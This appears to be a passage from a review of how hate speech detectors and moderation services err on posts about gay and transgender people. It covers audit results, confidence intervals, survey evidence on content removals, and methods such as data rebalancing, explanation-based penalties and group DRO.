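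Excess error measures a group's error rate relative to the average across groups, so a model that missed half the attacks on every group would have an excess of zero for each. If a model over-flags posts about both gay and transgender people, each group's errors raise the average and so reduce the other group's excess.

Tests that swap one group's name for another in the same sentence leave out abuse that makes sense for only one group. Replacing "transgender people" with "Muslims" in a sentence about misgendering would produce nonsense, so no shared template can test for it. A detector could do equally well on every group in a swapped test and still miss the most common attacks on transgender people. The comparison is also valid only if the swap doesn't change the correct label, and sometimes it does. "I'm proud to be gay" and "I'm proud to be white" differ by one word, but many readers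 would interpret the second very differently.

### The HateBench replication

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication of HateBench, shows how hard it can be to interpret even a very large gap. The researchers tested detectors on the original texts, new texts from nine language models, and the comments from Measuring Hate Speech. The original paper did not give its thresholds, so they reconstructed them from the published data after contacting its authors. For their own tests, they chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 score.

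Every detector except BERT-HateXplain seemed to fail badly on text about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because people have often used "gay" as an insult online.

When they ran the same analysis on the original study's results, the pattern disappeared, so they concluded that their thresholds were responsible. Thresholds can have this effect, and Perspective is fairly sensitive to the choice of threshold, since its F1 score drops steeply on both sides of the best one.

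However, the thresholds don't explain the results well. A lower threshold produces more flags, but BERT-HateXplain, whose threshold fell most compared with the original study, was the only detector without the problem. Perspective's threshold stayed fairly close to the original.

The counts are also too high. Perspective could not have wrongly flagged 508 harmless texts about gay people, because the original and new datasets together contain only about 313. The original dataset has 222 texts about gay people, about 138 of them harmless. The design for the new dataset called for six prompts, three repetitions, nine models and three ways of prompting each model, which makes 486 texts per group. After the researchers removed refusals, 314 new texts about gay people remained, of which 44% were hateful, leaving about 175 harmless texts.

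Perspective's overall results on the original dataset were similar in both studies. Its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 77.0% in the replication and 77.4% in the first study. It caught 87.3% of the hateful texts in the replication and 86.7% in the first study. These figures imply about 950 false flags across all 34 groups in the replication and about 920 in the first study. An increase of about 30 can't account for hundreds of new false flags on text about gay people.

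The 508 may come from the comments in Measuring Hate Speech, which is large enough to contain that many, or from an error in the analysis. Becker and colleagues don't explain the numbers, and the caption of the chart they discuss refers to the HateBench texts. Until someone traces the source, the counts are not good evidence that Perspective over-flags text about gay people.

In the original study, Perspective had its lowest F1 score among the 34 groups on generated texts about gay people (0.667) and its highest on texts about Christians (0.933). Differences in the share of hateful texts explain very little of this gap. The study averaged F1 over the hateful and harmless classes, and if Perspective had made errors at its overall rates on both groups, the scores would have been about 0.81 and 0.82. But F1 combines both kinds of error, so the low score alone doesn't show whether Perspective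 over-flagged harmless texts about gay people or missed hateful ones.

The new dataset's labels may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Becker and colleagues labelled the new texts with a language model, GPT-5-mini. When they tested it on the original texts, it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians but 0.771 for texts about non-binary people. As with biased human labels, a detector that made the same mistakes would be scored as correct.

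### What 50 posts can establish

Many tests contain few posts about transgender people, so the 95% confidence interval around a measured rate is wide. One standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In the formula, p is the measured rate, n is the number of posts, and z is 1.96. The table applies it to tests with 50 posts about transgender people.

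| Posts in the test | Result | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmless | flags 5 | 10% false positives | 4% to 21% |
| 50 harmless | flags none | 0% false positives | 0% to 7% |
| 25 harmless, 25 hateful | misses 5 of the 25 hateful | 20% false negatives | 9% to 39% |
| 40 harmless, 10 hateful | misses 2 of the 10 hateful | 20% false negatives | 6% to 51% |

Suppose the detector's false positive rate is 5% for posts about other groups, and it flags five of 50 harmless posts about transgender people. With so few posts, its true rate for posts about transgender people could be the same 5% or four times as high. Even if it flagged none of the 50, the true rate could still be 7%, higher than for other groups.

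The last row is closest to a typical sample of real posts, most of which are harmless. Only ten of the 50 test posts can show whether the detector misses abuse, so the interval is consistent with anything from an excellent detector to one that misses half the attacks.

A researcher would need about 430 harmless posts about each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between actual false positive rates of 10% and 5%. When many groups are compared, some will appear to differ by chance. With 50 identity terms and no real bias, the rates for about two or three terms would fall outside a 95% range.

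An identity-swapped test can detect a gap with fewer sentences because it removes some of the random variation. Suppose a detector flags ten of 50 harmless sentences that mention transgender people and four of 50 that mention Christians. If the two sets of sentences are unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Now suppose the two sets are identical except for the group named, and the detector flags both versions of four sentences and only the transgender version of six. Without bias, the detector would be equally likely to flag either version of each of those six sentences, and the chance that it would flag the same group's version in all six is about 3%. This is stronger evidence of bias, but only for sentences like the 50 in the test.

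## What audits of detectors find for LGBT people

### HateCheck in 2020

The sentences in Wang and Song's identity-swapped test come from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong, and wrote 3,728 short test cases, 2,563 of them hateful. Each case tests one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a sentence that quotes hate to condemn it. Five trained annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

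They tested four detectors. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on 24,783 tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, the other on 99,996 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. About one in 20 tweets in each corpus was hateful. The other two were the commercial services Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5 on its "identity attack" score, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each detector classified correctly.

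| Group named | BERT, Davidson corpus | BERT, Founta corpus | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Transgender people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

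Every group has the same 421 sentences, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, so a detector that flagged everything would classify 77.2% correctly and one that flagged nothing would classify 22.8%. On the sentences about gay and transgender people, Perspective scored only 3.6 points higher than flagging everything would, and SiftNinja scored barely higher than flagging nothing would.

Perspective's scores were even across the seven groups, but it often flagged sentences that weren't hateful. Across all the groups, it flagged 16% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]", 46% of positive ones such as "I love [group]", and 96% of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". It also flagged more than 80% of the sentences that condemned someone else's hate. Because accuracy combines missed hate with wrongly flagged sentences, the even scores could also hide more over-flagging for gay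 people than for other groups.

Comparing the two BERT models gives better evidence about uneven data, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in their training corpus. Switching from the Davidson corpus to the Founta corpus cut accuracy for disabled people by 34 points and raised it for women by 17, but changed it by less than half a point for gay and transgender people. The choice of corpus can favour some groups over others, but here it mainly affected groups other than LGBT people.

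The low score for women may be due more to how the training data was labeled than to how many examples it contained. Davidson and colleagues separated hateful tweets from offensive ones, and Röttger and colleagues treated the offensive ones as non-hateful when training their model. The model passed all 15 reclaimed uses of the b-word but flagged all 47 reclaimed uses of "queer" and two forms of the f-slur. It may have learned which slurs the annotators tended to label offensive and which they tended to label hateful.

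Perspective flagged all 32 reclaimed uses of the f-slur. Its overall score on reclaimed slurs implies that it did not flag 12 of the 15 uses of "queer", which fits the idea that a detector can learn a word's harmless uses once people outside the LGBT community use it too. With so few sentences, the exact rates are not very reliable.

### Five commercial services in 2024

In the next audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. Three of their four corpora, Civil Comments, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contain posts that people wrote. The fourth, ToxiGen, contains machine-generated sentences that mostly express hate without slurs.

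The researchers used pinned AUC to compare eight groups, including LGBTQIA+ people. They gave every group equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so differing abuse rates could not distort the metric much. The table shows each service's pinned AUC for LGBTQIA+ people, followed by the range for the other groups.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.85 (0.86–0.96) | 0.90 (0.70–0.88) | 0.69 (0.68–0.86) |
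| Google | 0.60 (0.45–0.73) | 0.83 (0.31–0.82) | 0.57 (0.41–0.76) |
| Microsoft | 0.60 (0.58–0.73) | 0.75 (0.72–0.81) | 0.49 (0.57–0.71) |
| OpenAI | 0.72 (0.73–0.87) | 0.95 (0.84–0.93) | 0.86 (0.82–0.93) |
| Perspective | 0.86 (0.87–0.98) | 0.89 (0.76–0.90) | 0.73 (0.72–0.90) |

On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all performed worst for LGBTQIA+ people. On HateXplain, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all performed best for them. The posts must account for the reversal, since the services were the same. Much of HateXplain's hate comes from Gab, where attacks are often crude. The news commenters in Civil Comments argue about same-sex marriage and religion in more ordinary language, which is probably harder to classify and label. An audit that used only one of these datasets would have reached a misleading conclusion about how the services treat LGBT people.

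Hartmann and colleagues then replaced words such as "gay" with counterparts such as "straight" and measured the change in score, using sentences from HateXplain and the templates of Dixon and colleagues. Overall, LGBTQIA+ words raised scores more than words for any other group, although in Amazon's service words for Muslims and Jews raised them more. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. An increase of 0.24 would move a harmless sentence from 0.35 to 0.59, above a threshold of 0.5.

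The swaps provide much less evidence about transgender people. The word list included "trans" and "transexual" but not "transgender", and the researchers replaced the first two with "straight", which describes sexual orientation, not gender identity. The natural counterpart would be "cisgender", though that word has associations of its own. The researchers reported no separate figure for transgender words.

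They also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by masking words and measuring the change in score. For every service, a word for gay or queer people was among the five strongest contributors to false positives in at least one of the two corpora they examined. For Perspective, "gay" was the strongest contributor on HateXplain. "Bathroom" was among the strongest contributors to Microsoft's missed hate on HateXplain. This could reflect attacks on transgender people written in everyday vocabulary, but one word is not enough evidence for that.

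Hartmann and colleagues suspect that most sentences containing "gay" in the services' training data are labeled as hate speech. Such data exists, since 76% of the sentences with LGBTQIA+ words that they took from the HateXplain dataset were toxic. But the companies disclose little about their training data, so this suspicion remains unconfirmed.

The evidence on missed abuse is weaker. The services had trouble with ToxiGen's indirect hate. OpenAI's missed 33% of it and Perspective missed 75%. The abstract singles out LGBTQIA+ people as affected by this failure, but the discussion of individual groups says the services most often missed abuse of disabled, Asian and Latinx people. The low AUCs for LGBTQIA+ people on ToxiGen don't settle the matter, because they could come from high scores on harmless sentences or low scores on hateful ones.

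### Seven systems, one set of sentences

Platforms that moderate with different models may treat the same post differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much the choice of model matters. They combined 125 group names with hateful phrases and optional calls to action to make 958,500 sentences, such as "All [group] are a plague on society". They added about 380,000 positive and neutral sentences and ran them all through seven systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

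The systems scored attacks involving sexual orientation higher on average (0.82 out of 1) than attacks in any of the other 11 categories, and their scores varied least in that category. The averages were 0.77 for gender and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. On these sentences, the systems seem less likely to miss attacks on gay people than most other attacks.

The 0.82 mostly reflects slurs, however. Five of the eight names in the sexual orientation category appear to be slurs, which raise scores by themselves. The category probably also includes "straight people". "Transgender people" and three anti-transgender slurs seem to belong to the gender category, along with men, women and three slurs against women. Neither category average therefore measures how well the systems protect gay or transgender people when an attacker uses the group's ordinary name.

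Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. These averages cover many groups, but they suggest that newer systems rarely treat simple praise of a group as hate.

The systems' scores differed much more for positive sentences containing slurs. Sentences such as "All [slur]s are great people" scored 0.52 on average when the slur was homophobic. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as implicit hate because the slur is derogatory, but a gay man could write one about his friends without hate. The test sentences come without an author or conversation, so the 0.52 average can't be classed as over-flagging or under-flagging.

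For 98 of the 125 group names, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2. Different wording in the instructions doesn't explain this disagreement, because each of the four general-purpose language models gave almost the same answers when the researchers tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. A gay user who moves from one platform to another could therefore face a different standard even if neither platform changed its rules.

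### Four language models in 2026

In the most recent and most carefully controlled audit, Wang and Song ran four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on HateCheck on September 24 and 25, 2026. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a short reason, then calculated how much each group's error exceeded that of the other six groups on the shared templates.

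The first column gives each model's balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck, the average of the share of hateful sentences it caught and the share of harmless ones it passed. The second gives the share of hateful templates for which changing the group changed the model's verdict. The last two give excess missed hate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Verdict depends on group | Excess for women | Excess for immigrants |
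|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Three models missed significantly more attacks on women, and Hy4 also missed more attacks on immigrants. For every other group, including gay and transgender people, the confidence interval included zero in all four models.

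On these sentences, all four models caught nearly every attack on gay and transgender people. It seems unlikely that the near-zero excess reflects a high miss rate for every group, or that there is a gap too small for the test to find. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 attacks on women, or 9.2%, and the excess of 8.3 points implies that it missed about 0.9% of attacks on the other six groups. That is about 18 misses, of which 15 were attacks on immigrants, leaving about three among the 1,625 attacks on gay, transgender, Black and disabled people and Muslims. The same calculation leaves at most about five for each of the other models.

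The models' stated reasons suggest how they treated women differently. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike" but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the attack on women, its explanations described that attack as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and Wang and Song treat them only as the model's stated criteria.

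The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which includes sex, gender identity and sexual orientation among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. GLM's stayed almost the same, at 1.5.

The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and it made Hy4 worse at protecting them. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output included the reason that immigrants were not on the list. If a platform's written moderation policy left gender identity off its list of protected characteristics, a model that read the list this literally might stop recognising attacks on transgender people, even if it had caught them before. Wang and Song did not test that case.

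False positives for gay people mainly involved reclaimed slurs and words with a second, harmless meaning, as in "I had this queer feeling we were being watched". HateCheck includes such test cases only for some groups, which also inflated GLM's raw false positive rate for Black people to 10.4%, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, and on the templates shared across groups, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points.

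Leaving out slurs makes sense when testing whether a model reacts to the word "gay", but not when estimating how often it flags gay people's posts, because gay people do use reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found that eight other systems judged such uses poorly. HateCheck's 47 reclaimed uses of the f-slur and "queer" are too few and too artificial to show how often systems misjudge them on a real platform.

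The four models also made some errors unrelated to the group. MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. All four flagged 24 insults such as "You are human garbage", which are labeled harmless in HateCheck because they don't attack a protected group. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would catch few of MiniMax's mistakes, because its reported confidence was at least 90% in 84% of them.

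### Why the audits disagree

The simplest explanation is that detectors have improved. In 2020, Perspective correctly left unflagged 16% of the HateCheck sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, while MiniMax, the least accurate overall of the four newer models, left 84% unflagged. The BERT models correctly classified between 69% and 74% of the sentences about gay and transgender people, a lower share than they would have reached by flagging every sentence. The newer models missed almost none of the attacks, and GLM wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of harmless sentences about either group.

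Detectors haven't improved equally for every group. Wang and Song see the gap for women as a flaw that has persisted since Röttger and colleagues found it in BERT. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 gap was in overall accuracy, Perspective and SiftNinja had hardly any gap, and the Founta model did worse on disabled people than on women. Still, a detector can evidently have a balanced accuracy above 0.95 and a serious gap between groups.

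HateCheck may also be too easy. Its sentences average about nine words, most of the hateful ones attack a group by name, and none depends on an earlier message. The test also leaves out misgendering and dogwhistles. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The 2026 results are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch abuse that never uses the word "transgender".

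HateCheck has been public since 2020, so later models may also have seen its sentences and labels in training, and Wang and Song did not test for this. Even a model that has not seen them can learn from similar sentences. Vidgen and colleagues trained a model on texts that annotators had written to fool earlier versions, and it correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful sentences and 93% of its harmless ones. They warned that the test might not be independent, because the annotators had exploited many of the weaknesses that HateCheck covers. So a small model trained on the right examples could come close to the 2026 scores six years earlier. Testing the newer models on freshly written templates would show how much of their success depends on familiarity.

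Perspective's results illustrate how much the kind of text matters. On HateCheck, its accuracy varied by just over one point across seven groups. On Civil Comments, its pinned AUC ranged from 0.86 for LGBTQIA+ people to 0.98 for Latinx people. The two tests used different measures, and the service may have changed in the more than three years between them.

Some of the gap on Civil Comments may exist because comments about gay marriage are harder to judge than comments about Latinx people. That can't be the whole explanation, since *Lost in Moderation* found that swapping "gay" into a sentence raised its score when nothing else changed. Biased labels in Civil Comments could also add to the gap.

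Most of the evidence that detectors over-flag text about gay people comes from tests of services as they were in 2024 or earlier. The evidence that the problem has shrunk comes from 2026 tests that used short templates. None of these audits tested the 2026 models on natural posts about LGBT people. The HateBench replication by Becker and colleagues came closest because it used some real comments, but its reported error counts are too doubtful to settle the question. Newer models seem to handle simple sentences about gay and transgender people well, but their performance on arguments, jokes and coded abuse remains uncertain.

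### Removals that users experience

Audits measure what a detector does with a text, but not whether users' posts stay up. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 American adults, including 151 transgender people. The survey asked respondents whether a social media site had taken down any of their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender respondents, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. Among transgender respondents, 19% had lost an account, compared with 10% of cisgender respondents.

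After adjusting for age, race, politics and other factors, the odds of reporting a content removal were 3.2 times as high for transgender people as for others (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.1). For lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer people they were 1.2 times as high, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.7, so the survey found no clear difference. The audits of detectors would suggest a different pattern, because Perspective and its rivals reacted most strongly to the word "gay".

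The reasons for the removals partly explain the mismatch. In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed descriptions from 66 transgender people who had lost content or accounts. Fourteen had lost posts, including links about gender-affirming surgery, that a site had treated as adult content although they seemed to follow its rules. One person said a site had flagged cat videos as inappropriate sexual content. Only one had lost a post that the researchers classed as hate speech, and only one had lost a post for using a slur about themselves.

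A hate speech detector could still have contributed to some of these removals. Ten of the 66 had lost posts that insulted or criticised a dominant group, such as men or white people, and hate speech rules often protect those groups too. Six had lost posts about queer subjects. But nobody outside the platforms could tell which of these removals began with software, or what kind of software it was.

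Some well-documented cases concern images. In *Misgendered During Moderation*, Mayworm, Albert and Haimson examined Instagram's removal of two transgender users' posts that showed their bare chests, a case that the Oversight Board took up in 2022. Training a detector on balanced text would have made no difference there. In other cases, moderation starts with user reports. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites research on organised campaigns in which harassers report LGBTQ+ users to get them silenced or banned.

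The survey figures also have limits. Respondents reported their own removals, which the researchers couldn't check against platform records. The figures cover only removals that people disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra transgender participants, so the sample doesn't represent all Americans. Transgender users may also post more, or post more often on sites with strict rules.

A gap in removals doesn't prove a gap in error rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose every harmless post has a 0.3% chance of wrongful removal. Someone who writes 100 posts in a year then has a 26% chance of losing at least one. If a transgender user also writes 100 posts, 20 of them about gender, and software wrongly removes 2% of those 20, that user's chance is 48%. But a user who wrote 205 posts with a 0.3% risk on each would have a 46% chance. The survey's gap between 26% and 46% could therefore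 come from biased software or from more posting.

Better evidence would have to come from the platforms' own records, and Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that users can see very little of how sites make these decisions. More recent reports describe events without measuring rates. Jiang's *Caught in the Filter* cites an ABC News report from January 2025 in which Meta blamed a technical error for the removal of LGBTQIA+ groups' Facebook posts. The error could equally have been in a detector or in some other part of the system. It is also unclear whether a detector caused the wave of suspensions that Repro Uncensored counted in November 2026.

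Removing less content overall wouldn't necessarily serve LGBT users. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared people's reactions to identical comments and found that lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were slightly more likely than others to ask for removal, with predicted probabilities of 0.33 and 0.31. The study measured readers' preferences rather than platforms' removal decisions.

To connect detectors with removals, a platform would need to record what triggered each removal (a hate speech model, an image model or a user's report), which rule the reviewer applied, and whether an appeal succeeded. Researchers could then take posts that mention LGBT people and a matched set that do not, and have people label both after seeing the surrounding conversation. They could compare how often the hate speech model alone led to a wrongful removal in each set, without guessing any author's identity.

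## Does rebalancing the data remove the disparity?

The argument for rebalancing has four premises:

1. Uneven representation in the training corpus causes the gap between groups in a detector's errors.
2. Developers can measure the unevenness and change it.
3. Changing it evens out the errors.
4. The change costs little elsewhere.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change the corpus, or the way the model learns from it, and then retrain the model. If the disparity shrinks and nothing else has changed, the uneven data was probably part of the cause. This isn't certain, because adding harmless texts about gay people could also offset a bias that came from careless labels or pre-trained word vectors. If the disparity remains, the developer may have balanced the wrong thing, since a corpus can be uneven in how often it mentions a group, what share of those mentions are abusive, or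 how varied they are.

### Adding 4,620 harmless texts

Dixon and colleagues identified the identity terms with the most disproportionate share of toxic comments, then added harmless texts containing those terms to their 127,820 Wikipedia comments. They took the new texts from Wikipedia articles, so they didn't have to label them all. Of the 1,000 they checked, 99.5% were harmless. Harmless comments containing the terms would have matched the original data more closely, but they were scarce, which had caused the problem.

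Dixon and colleagues aimed to give the texts containing each term the same toxic share as the whole corpus, rather than equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The corpus had roughly 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments containing "gay", so about 100 more harmless ones would have made the numbers equal. But "gay" would still have been about nine times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, because the corpus contains far more harmless comments overall. Bringing the toxic share down to the corpus's 9.6% takes about 3,200 extra harmless texts, after which the word alone is no evidence of whether a comment is toxic. By this rough estimate, "gay" accounts for about two thirds of the texts they added.

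They trained the same network ten times on each of three corpora: the original, one with the 4,620 chosen texts, and one with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles.

| Training corpus | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | Pinned AUC equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 6.37 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
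| With random texts | 77.72 | 36.91 | 6.84 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With chosen texts | 52.94 | 30.73 | 4.07 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

A single model's false positive equality difference can't exceed about 50 when there are about 50 terms, so the published sums probably cover all ten training runs. If they do, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

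The random texts are a useful control because adding the article texts also makes the corpus 3.6% larger, lowers the share of toxic texts and introduces encyclopaedic prose. Adding the random texts did all of this, but the gap between terms grew slightly. The improvement must therefore have come from the identity terms in the chosen texts, which is good evidence that the high rate of abuse in training texts containing words such as "gay" caused part of the over-flagging.

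Rebalancing seems to have done little harm to overall performance, since AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001. But so few of those comments are likely to contain "gay" that a detector could get much worse at recognising attacks on gay people with little change in AUC. The results on the template sentences are more reassuring, because the gaps in missed abuse narrowed too, even though the new texts contained almost no abuse.

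Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that performance was still uneven. One likely reason is the kind of text they added. An article about marriage law gives a model harmless examples of "gay" in encyclopaedic prose, but few sentences like "I am a gay man".

Another likely reason is that they balanced one word at a time. "Bisexual" was already rarer in toxic comments than in the corpus as a whole, so under their rule it got no extra texts, although it had one of the highest false positive rates. It could benefit only indirectly, if the network learned to associate "gay" less strongly with toxicity. Adding harmless texts also didn't add examples of abuse, so the corpus still had only about five toxic comments containing "transgender".

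### Changing how the model learns

If uneven data does its damage by teaching a model to react to certain words, a developer could suppress the reaction and leave the corpus alone. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried this with BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus. They first estimated how much a word w contributes to the score of a post x:

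φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". The average covers many versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the words around w, so φ(w) measures what the word contributes whatever its neighbours are. They then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary training loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The sum covers the identity terms in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "gay" raises the score by 2 on average, the penalty is 0.4 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 1. The model can avoid the penalty by giving the word no weight of its own, and can still learn that particular combinations of words are hateful.

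Kennedy and colleagues compared the penalty with deleting 25 identity terms, including "homosexual" and "muslim", from every text. To measure over-flagging, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these terms and assumed that none was hate speech. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | F1 for hate on Gab | Hateful posts caught | News articles correctly passed |
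|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Deleting the terms | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

Deletion cut the share of news articles wrongly flagged from 22% to 10%, but the detector missed more hate, presumably because the text no longer showed whom a post was about. The strong penalty cut wrongful flags just as much, and the detector did not miss more hate. On a second corpus, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the differences were smaller because the detector already left 92% of the articles unflagged after ordinary training.

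These results support the view that associations between identity terms and hate cause over-flagging, but they show that a developer can weaken those associations without changing the corpus. How much this helps LGBT people is less clear. News articles are very different from posts, and Kennedy and colleagues report no separate error rates for words about gay people. "Homosexuality" fell 1,368 places in their ranking of words by influence on the score, while "infection" rose 2,556. Two forms of the f-slur stayed in the top 20, so the penalty probably does little for people who use the slur affectionately.

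Shah and colleagues also changed the model. Their version compares each word, in context, with the names of the hate categories and adds the closest match to the word's representation. Training encourages these word-level judgments to agree with the label of the whole text. This is meant to let the model treat "gay" differently in an insult than in a harmless sentence. On the texts from Vidgen and colleagues, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.57 for gay men, from 0.67 to 0.74 for gay people, and from 0.75 to 0.78 for transgender people. It fell from 0.73 to 0.71 for women and from 0.86 to 0.82 for South Asian people.

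Average accuracy across the 15 groups rose from 0.71 to 0.74, while overall accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.77. The spread between groups shrank from 0.14 to 0.10. Shah and colleagues call this spread the variance, but it matches the standard deviation of the accuracies they list.

The gain for gay men may be only a few texts. If the test contained 30 texts about them, the new model caught about four more. The accuracies probably measure only missed abuse, so the new model may also have produced more false positives. On HateXplain, the same method lowered accuracy for gay people from 0.76 to 0.73.

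### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group. Suppose that 1% of comments are harmless mentions of gay people. Model A has an average loss of 0.9 on them and 0.1 on everything else, or 0.108 overall. Model B has 0.3 and 0.12, or about 0.122 overall. Ordinary training prefers A, although B treats gay people far better and is only slightly worse for everyone else. A method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

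minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

It would select B, whose worst group has a loss of 0.3. In practice, the method keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss.

The standard test for rebalancing methods in this field is part of the *WILDS* benchmarks (2020) and uses about 450,000 comments from Civil Comments. It covers eight identities, including "LGBTQ", which merges labels such as gay, bisexual and transgender. Splitting the comments about each identity into toxic and harmless gives 16 groups. A detector's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, so over-flagging harmless comments about one identity can lower the score even when average accuracy is high.

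A DistilBERT model with standard training classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but only 56.0% in its worst group. Showing the model toxic and harmless comments equally often during training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy to 89.8%, which is about 3,200 more mistakes on the 133,782 test comments. Group DRO with two groups, toxic and harmless, had about the same results. The table gives the Group DRO model's errors for five of the eight identities.

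| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| Muslim | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Black | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 26.6% | 21.2% |

Even after this correction, the detector flagged harmless comments about LGBTQ people more than three times as often as harmless comments about Christians. This isn't surprising, since the training balanced toxic comments against harmless ones without regard to identity.

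The researchers then also balanced the comments by whether they mentioned Black people, the group with the most false positives. Accuracy on comments about Black people improved slightly, but accuracy on harmless comments about LGBTQ people got worse. Rebalancing to correct errors for one group can therefore increase errors for another group that the model already handles badly. Treating every combination of label and identities as its own group, 512 in all, did not help much either. *WILDS* also notes that some of the gap may exist because some comments are harder to judge, but the smaller groups have too few comments to test this.

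Complicated training methods may not be necessary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared several of them with simple balancing on the same comments, using BERT. They divided the comments into four groups, based on whether a comment mentioned any of the identities and whether it was labelled toxic.

| Method | Uses identity labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
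|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 61.3% |
| Discarding harmless comments until classes are equal | no | 51.2% |
| Sampling classes equally often | no | 67.5% |
| Discarding comments until all four groups are equal | yes | 71.8% |
| Sampling the four groups equally often | yes | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | yes | 69.9% |

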